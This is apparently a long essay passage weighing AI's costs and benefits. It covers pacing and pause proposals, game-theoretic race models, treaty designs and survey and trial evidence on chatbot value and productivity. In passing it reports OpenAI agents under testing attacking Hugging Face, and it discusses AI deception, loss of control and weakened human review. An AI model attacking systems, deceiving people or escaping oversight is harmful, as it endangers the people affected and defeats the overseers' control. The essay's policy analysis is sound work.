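Basu and Weibull reserve the term "knowledge curse" for a stranger case, in which people gain no new options and only learn more about the ones they have. Suppose two people each choose between A and B, and the world is in one of two states, each half the time. In the first state, A is the better choice for each person, and they get 4 points each if both choose it. In the second, they get 102 points each if both choose A, but either can get one more by switching to B alone, and if both switch they get only 2 each. If they can't tell the states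 apart, they do best to choose A every time, and they average (4 + 102) ÷ 2 = 53 points each. Once they can tell, they choose A in the first state and B in the second, and their average falls to (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.

In this example, an informed person always earns half a point more on average than an uninformed one, however many others are informed. Everyone therefore has a reason to learn, provided that learning takes little effort, even though average earnings fall from 53 to 3 as a result. Basu and Weibull suggest face masks in an epidemic as a real case. People who know only that a virus is dangerous on average may all wear masks. If they learn that the present strain is fairly mild, each may stop, although everyone would be better off if they all kept wearing them.

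The numbers are invented, and the paper shows only that knowledge can do this, not how often it does. In a 2026 article for Mint, Basu wrote that artificial general intelligence could be such a discovery. He did not model this as a game, and his main worries were lost wages and the concentration of power. The paper's remedies are laws that require or forbid certain acts, taxes on harmful choices, and moral norms. If people care enough about the common good, the curse disappears and more knowledge is always useful.

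### The leisure people gained anyway

Americans have more leisure than their grandparents did, which suggests that inventions don't generally use up the time they save. *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) found that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by about six to nine hours a week for men, who did less paid work, and four to eight for women, who did less housework. The working paper (Aguiar and Hurst, 2006) equates this with 5 to 10 extra weeks of holiday a year and reports that less-educated adults gained the most.

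Some of the gain depends on what counts as leisure. Ramey (2007), in *How Much Has Leisure Really Increased*, objects that activities were classified differently in different years and that some of those counted as leisure are not much enjoyed. Her corrected figures are lower but still show a gain of one to four hours for men and three to five for women. They do not show that technology caused the gain, and an extra hour of leisure can still feel rushed.

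Appliances may also have freed women to take paid jobs. In the United States, the share of married women in the labour force rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980, and some economists have therefore called appliances "engines of liberation". The timing does not fit this explanation well, since appliances had spread widely before women's housework fell by much. *Less Work For Mother?* argues that most women took jobs because they needed the money, and that machines helped by making the double load of paid work and housework bearable. Counting hours of housework misses this large benefit, because a woman who had to carry water and scrub sheets by hand could hardly have worked full time as well without ruining her health.

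Medicine helped even more. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles could need a month of care at home, and pneumonia could mean six months in bed. Mothers did most of the nursing. Rising standards did not cancel out the time medicine saved them, and one child's good health did not make another child worse off.

The most common reply to Illich and Cowan is that hardly anyone gives these inventions up. This is good evidence in favor of the washing machine. Families could go back to the washboard without losing friends or work, but they don't. It is weaker evidence for the car, because a family that sells its car in a town built for drivers still has to live in that town. It proves very little about TikTok, whose users kept using it while offering to pay for its removal.

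### Which uses of AI would make life harder

The complaint is most likely to hold where people use AI to get ahead of one another. A better application, a sharper legal letter or a more polished college essay helps mainly because other people's are worse, and that advantage disappears once everyone has the same tool. The complaint also tends to hold where someone else decides how to use the time saved, as employers usually do, or where institutions stop offering the older way of doing things.

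This objection is likely to fail where the benefit does not depend on other people lacking the technology. A chatbot helps the receptionist understand her father's hospital letters no matter how many other people have one. A cure for his illness would be the clearest case. The objection therefore largely does not apply to curing disease, the strongest of the builders' promises, but it applies much more to their promise of free time. A more capable system could increase both the uses that help people regardless of who else has it and the uses that help only when others lack it, and sales figures would not be enough to tell which had grown more.

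Rules can sometimes keep the benefit and prevent the race. Governments could require public services and large companies to keep a phone line answered by a person, which would leave AI optional for customers at some cost to the companies. A job site could limit each applicant to 10 applications a month. In the example above, each person would then spend half an hour instead of five hours, and an employer would know that the applicant had picked that firm over 90 others.

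## Two middle views: an ordinary technology, or a slower pace

A cap on job applications is the kind of rule that societies have long made for new technology, usually after it has caused trouble. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary rules like this can deal with AI too, because they expect it to change society slowly. Others, including Amodei, expect it to change society fast, and want companies to keep building more capable systems, but more slowly.

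In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

### Methods, products and habits

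Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods (such as a better language model), the products developers build with them, and adoption, which requires people to change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but products take longer when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and the driving produced better data. That took more than two decades because letting the cars learn by trial and error would have been too dangerous.

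Good test results can also mislead. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

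Adoption is slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI may be spreading no faster. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more.

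If this is right, a more capable model changes little when it first appears. A new model could perhaps ring the dental practice's patients tomorrow, but somebody would have to connect it to the practice's records, insurers would have to accept its calls, and the owner would have to learn what mistakes it makes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such adjustments to take decades across the economy. They also expect that as automated work gets cheaper, people will move into work that machines do not yet do. They present this as the median outcome and do not claim to know what would come after it.

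### How the view has held up in 2026

Some recent evidence fits this view. The best models can work for a week on tasks that a computer can check, yet METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks, because a computer can check a proof, as it can a game of chess, and failed attempts hurt nobody. Drug trials and economic policy don't give such quick feedback. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

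Other evidence counts against their argument that the speed of progress in methods matters little because AI's risks come mainly from its use in the world. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still undergoing tests, so slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would not have prevented the attack.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against people who want to do harm. A criminal needs only one working method to attack a hospital, which may need years to change its computer systems safely. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December, US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption. He took this as a warning about what AI might crack next, though he added that the situation was not yet clear.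 Changing the encryption means replacing software almost everywhere, and attackers can start with whoever is slowest to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold however fast methods improved. That is a good defence when it comes to jobs and productivity, since factories and offices would still take time to reorganise. It is much weaker for loss of control, which could begin inside a company that adopts its own models immediately.

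They would prepare for catastrophes by making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty about what AI is doing. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, the likelier harms would be familiar ones such as inequality.

### The trouble with the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman". Today's AI has no consciousness, feelings or sense of its place in the world, she argues, so a faster problem-solver is not "more than human". At a conference in 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio why he kept using the term. She shares his worry about unreliable AI in weapons and vital infrastructure, but thinks calling AI superhuman leads people to undervalue what is most important about themselves.

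Vallor's complaint about the language is fair, and it would apply to anyone who measured a receptionist's worth by how many letters she could write. But the argument about control depends on what a system can do, and a chess program can win without feeling anything. Vallor also described AI tools in 2024 as answering the questions people choose to ask, which no longer describes agents that work alone for days.

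James O'Sullivan's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (December 2025) makes a more political criticism, that talk of superhuman AI serves the companies that make it. Anthropic's recent history gives this some support. Its Nasdaq listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei published the second of his essays on slowing down, and the company's shares rose by about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, but the warning that the product was dangerous evidently did not put investors off.

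A company's warning can be good for its business and also true. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute have no AI products to sell, and their warnings are stronger than Anthropic's. A company's self-interest is a reason to check its claims against evidence from people it does not pay.

### What a slower pace is for

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI, the most capable kind, without ending it. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for this in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By August the AI race had slowed a little. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

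Amodei took up the phrase in September. He thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes even another year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) would greatly reduce the risk and give the public time to discuss how it wants to use the technology.

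His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already host government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
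3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

In November, Amodei added principles for a US law. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set a "speed limit", under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop its successors. The limit is meant to stop AI from building ever better AI without anyone understanding the results. The government could block a dangerous model, even one planned only for a company's internal use.

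Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. A year or two is enough only if researchers are already close to a solution.

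### How much time the measures would buy

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, which will now start in January instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, will move more than 100 other employees, and will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable.

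The AI Futures Project, which wants a longer slowdown, estimated the effect of these measures and some stronger ones. The figures in the table are from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
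| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
| A 60–90 day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| A 15% cap on the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027 | About a year before AI research begins to accelerate explosively |

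A six-week pause in training delays progress by only a few days because the rest of the research continues, and the next model can start from better ideas when training resumes. A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every model, so AI research always relies on help from somewhat older models. These estimates all have very wide margins of error, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Still, the measure that gets the most headlines appears to slow progress least.

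The cap would affect customers differently from a general halt. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company reduces the computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 64% of its total to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The receptionist might then get faster and cheaper access to the kind of chatbot she already likes, and the system that could replace her might arrive later. Auditors would check how companies used their computers, and the extra year would allow time to put lasting rules in place.

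At present, outsiders have to trust the companies. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, in a document where false statements carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened. The companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and OpenAI, which had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, had released a successor by late November. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, which could eventually make such promises easier to check.

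### Would China simply catch up?

The most common objection to any slowdown is that rivals will continue at full speed. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a US moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei estimates that the leading American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

But part of China's progress depends on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. These companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, copy proven methods, and use published ideas and leaked secrets. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would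 also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead over China by more, though probably not eliminate it. China is short of advanced chips, and each further improvement in AI takes several times as much computing as the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its computers would fall behind by less than one might expect. These estimates suggest that the United States could slow down for some months and keep its lead, even without China's agreement. That would not be long enough for those who think alignment will take many years, as Lifland does. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and try hard for a deal. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

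### When a pause serves both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask whether racing is in each country's interest. In their model, two countries each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause to make it safe. Racing improves a country's chances of getting there first, though a country that pauses may still do so. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% risk that it loses control of the superintelligence, with catastrophic results for both. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

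Suppose the states are evenly matched, a safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss is worth nothing. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time under one of the paper's settings. Its formulas then give a state these average scores, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be:

| | Catastrophe costs 100, rival pauses | Catastrophe costs 100, rival races | Catastrophe costs 300, rival pauses | Catastrophe costs 300, rival races |
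|---|---|---|---|---|
| You pause | 50 | 6 | 50 | −19 |
| You race | 57 | 28 | 33 | −3 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 28 points each, although they would get 50 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what opponents of a pause have in mind. If a catastrophe means a loss of 300 points, racing is better only when the rival also races. Once both states have paused, neither has a reason to start racing as long as it trusts the other to keep pausing.

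In general, a state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/0.15 − 1.

C is how bad a catastrophe would be and W is the winner's advantage over the loser, both as multiples of the value of a safe win. P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing helps. In the example, W = 1, P = 0.5 and B = 1.5, so pausing together makes sense once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser would still get 30% of the value of a safe win, W falls to 0.7 and the threshold falls to 0.8. With W = 1, each state should pause even if the other races when a catastrophe is more than about nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

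A lopsided race is harder to stop. A leader with a 95% chance of winning does best to pause whatever the other state does, because it will probably win anyway and racing adds needless risk. But the trailing state would join the pause only if a catastrophe were nearly four times as bad as winning is good. Below that threshold, it would keep racing in the hope of overtaking a cautious leader.

The paper shows that a race is not inevitable, but not that a moratorium is likely. Governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm is growing. But a government gives up much less by setting up an institute than by leaving a race. The model also has only two states and a single decision, and it leaves out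 how either state would know that the other had paused. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### A treaty and its price

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) address the problem of trust in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

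Countries would ban any training that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a thousandth of the cap Aguirre suggests. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would track down existing chips and follow new ones from the factory. Countries would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could take stronger action to disrupt a project if those failed.

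The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods would weaken its limits just as they would Aguirre's caps. If the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold each year, within five years a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take too few to be monitored. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Specialised work, such as that on self-driving cars, could continue.

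Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal, people would forgo useful new AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers, but they think an unregulated race carries a greater danger of tyranny, since it might leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a real prospect. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the world would be accepting intrusive controls to prevent something that is not going to happen.

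Scher and colleagues also do not accept resilience as a substitute. They argue that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, will be much cheaper than any defence, and that attackers may get a head start even where defenders can eventually win. They admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages.

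The US government has so far refused to slow AI development, but it has taken some smaller steps. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence later supported outside evaluators. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to talk further about AI. The hotline could help create the mutual trust that a joint pause would require, though it doesn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite having little trust in each other.

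### Why restraint may get harder

Peter Barnett (2026), who is also at MIRI, warns in *The Closing Window* that a government may lose the ability to stop while it waits, perhaps reasonably, for clearer evidence. His paper looks for events that would remove that ability.

Dangerous AI models are harder to control after they have been trained, for several technical reasons. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are fairly easy to detect, but the finished model can run on just a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner would struggle to prove that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor many small groups of computers instead of a few large data centres.

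Dependence on AI is another obstacle to restraint. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, the immediate losses from restraint become easier to see than the risks it prevents. Investors have put money into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. People attached to an AI companion may also object. Barnett acknowledges that lost jobs and misuse could instead turn the public in favour of restraint.

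Barnett recommends preparing now without stopping anything yet. Governments could require chips that report their location, keep chip-making in a few places, and make companies disclose what their systems can do. Disclosure should appeal to Narayanan and Kapoor too, since they want governments to reduce uncertainty. Barnett would also let people keep using existing AI during any halt, partly because this makes a halt easier to accept. A dental practice that relied on an AI assistant to book appointments would struggle if a government switched the assistant off, but could carry on as usual if the government only stopped the company from training a better one.

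## What people have gained so far

Researchers have begun to measure what existing AI is worth to the people who use it. They know a fair amount about how people use it and how it helps programmers, but much less about its benefits in health and education.

### What people use it for

Most people use chatbots for modest things. In February 2026, 42% of US adults said they used one to search for information, and 38% of employed adults said they used one for tasks at work, according to Pew Research Center. A fifth used one for medical advice, one in ten for emotional support, and 4% for company.

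Three in ten adults told Pew Research Center that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users feel more productive. Far fewer reported changes in other parts of their lives. Only 8% of adults said chatbots made them happier, and slightly more said chatbots hurt their relationships (7%) than helped them (6%).

British users are similar. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among people who used a chatbot at least weekly, 64% used it "very often" for practical tasks such as writing or looking up facts. 31% also used it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, and a quarter had what the survey called deep and meaningful conversations with it. Two-thirds of the whole sample trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health.

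The sample came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer surveys. Its users are more comfortable with technology than most people. Of those surveyed, 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. The figures are therefore better evidence of how people use chatbots than of how many people use them.

### What people would want to be paid to give it up

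Most users pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of what the tools are worth to them. Economists estimate the consumer surplus by offering people money to go without. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), each participant said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a single randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. Nobody had to name a price, which people find hard to do. The share who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value.

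Slides by Collis, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, give the shares behind an early version of the estimate:

| Monthly payment offered | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who would rather keep AI | 56% | 51% | 47% | 42% | 28% | 28% | 12% |

Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area under them up to $400 gives $98 per user per month. Multiplying that by 82.3 million American users and 12 months gives the $97 billion that Collis reported for 2024.

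People value AI unevenly. Nearly half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $1. About half of the $98 average comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, where at most 28% of users would still have refused the money.

The newer estimates are higher:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | about $3 | about $11 |
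| US users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The median for 2025 is uncertain, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues give it as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. Either way it rose several times over, so AI became more valuable to typical users as well as to enthusiasts. A third survey brought the total to $183 billion in July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

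These sums are large next to the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on these tools in 2025, so most of the benefit went to users rather than the companies. This supports Altman's comparison with the transistor, at least for now. The companies could later keep more of the value by raising prices or showing more advertising.

### Why the total can mislead

The $183 billion surplus may overstate how much better off American society is each year. The offers were hypothetical, so participants could say they would refuse $200 without losing any money. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the amount people demand the right measure for something they already have, but using the amount they would pay would probably lower the total. The participants came from Prolific, like those in the British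 survey, so they may value AI more than the average user does.

The surveys also ask each person about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it, so the total cannot show whether people are in a collective trap like TikTok's. If a job applicant wants $100 to stop using a chatbot, mainly because her rivals would keep using theirs, that $100 still counts as a benefit.

The total excludes losses to other people. A translator who has lost her customers to a chatbot may still value it for her own letters, and the survey would record only the value she gets from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list addiction and the loss of expertise among the effects they leave out, and say their study is not a full account of welfare.

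Some omissions make the total too low. About 12% of users refused even $500, but the estimate treats $500 as their limit. Going without AI for a year may be more than twelve times as bad as going without it for a month. The total also leaves out faster scientific research. It is best read as evidence that today's chatbots are worth having for many users, which is the easiest of the three questions about whether AI is worth it.

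### Who gets the time that AI saves

The best evidence on how much time AI chatbots save workers comes from Denmark, where researchers linked a survey to official records of pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses answers collected in late 2024 from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including teachers, office clerks, journalists and software developers. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported an average saving of 3% of working time, or about 72 minutes in a 40-hour week.

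Workers rarely took that time off. When asked how they used it, with more than one answer allowed, about 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks at work, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with similar workers who did not use chatbots, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found no effect on recorded hours or earnings and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Some users did find their work better or more enjoyable.

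AI also created new work. Even at workplaces that did not promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on new kinds of tasks because of them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Of teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% also reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI.

The records end in December 2024, before agents were common, and the time savings are the workers' own estimates. People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR trial, described in a blog post by Dubach, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

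That result is now out of date. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and could not get reliable results, partly because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR still thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did a year earlier. The refusals are evidence that programmers value the tools, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50.

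### What happened when a company demanded twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He would measure it in pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and controlled for other changes at the company by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

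The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average output rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44, or 2.09 times as many. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used the tools, and most of the gain came later, as developers used them more. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates, one of which could easily have been due to chance.

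The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. They did work slightly more, with active days rising from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and the share of activity outside normal hours rising from 7% to 11%. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the higher output, so AI did make the developers faster, but they did not work shorter weeks as a result.

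Their colleagues had to review the extra code, which doubled each reviewer's load. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The same drift away from human checks could turn the dental practice's assistant into an agent. The reduced human review at the company has done no obvious damage so far, since developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But that measure would not reflect security holes or code that will be hard to maintain.

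The company was a favourable place for the experiment. It let its staff use as much AI as they liked, and spending on one of the main tools rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He and his colleagues think other companies should expect smaller gains.

### More code, but not much more software

Customers benefit only if the extra code becomes something they can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about as active a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output grew among developers who adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone.

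| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to decide what to build, review it and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort.) Suppose the two matter equally at one stage. The output Y then depends on the amount of code X and human effort H as follows:

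Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did more work or AI took over their part.

Users seem to have gained even less than the rise in releases suggests. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores and in Chrome's store for browser extensions. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share of them found almost no users. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether people need longer to discover the good ones or the extra apps are not much use.

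The study covers public projects and app stores, so it misses the software that companies write for themselves, where many of the gains could be. Its figure for releases comes only from the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI.

### Health advice and learning

A fifth of Americans ask chatbots for medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such advice helps. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

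The chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full descriptions. The people who used them did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and were no better than people without a chatbot at naming a condition or deciding what to do. Participants often left out important symptoms, and they could not tell the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad ones. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also only imagining that they were ill. Still, the trial shows that a chatbot's own test score is a poor guide to how much its users will benefit.

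The receptionist uses her chatbot to understand letters from doctors. This is an easier job because the letters contain the facts, so she does not need to know which symptoms matter.

In education, the results depend heavily on how the tool works. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than pupils without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. They had apparently been copying answers. Other pupils used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and did not reveal the solution. They did 127% better in practice than pupils without a chatbot, but only about as well in the exam.

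Two other trials were more encouraging. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. But the trial covered only two lessons, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying. In Nigeria, a World Bank team found that six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past roughly 12% of the others. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

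### Which medical promises have reached patients

AI has already improved some medical care, though not in the way Amodei's essay describes. The best-tested example is breast cancer screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system read the scans and decided whether each needed one radiologist or two. Radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read and found 29% more cancers. Slightly fewer women developed cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 with normal screening), but the difference could be due to chance.

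New drugs developed with AI are further from reaching patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 people, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

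Both examples rely on specialised AI, so they fit the critics' argument for safer tools, but we can learn little from them about diseases that nobody understands. Much of what general-purpose systems have achieved in mathematics and biology is less than a year old, too recent for any resulting treatment to have passed its trials.

### Whether each new generation gives users more

The clearest evidence that more capable AI brings larger gains comes from programming. Demirer and colleagues found that early tools, which only completed the line a programmer was typing, raised commits by about 40% and releases by about 10%. Adding agents brought the total increases to 180% and 30%. Compared with the early tools alone, agents doubled commits but increased releases by only about 18%.

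They also followed people who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, soon after it came out. Its effect on their output was fairly steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Practice alone would probably have produced a more gradual rise.

He and his colleagues could not confirm this at their company. Output grew after each new model, but it grew just as much after an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model came out. The developers were also using AI more each month, so the study cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of more use.

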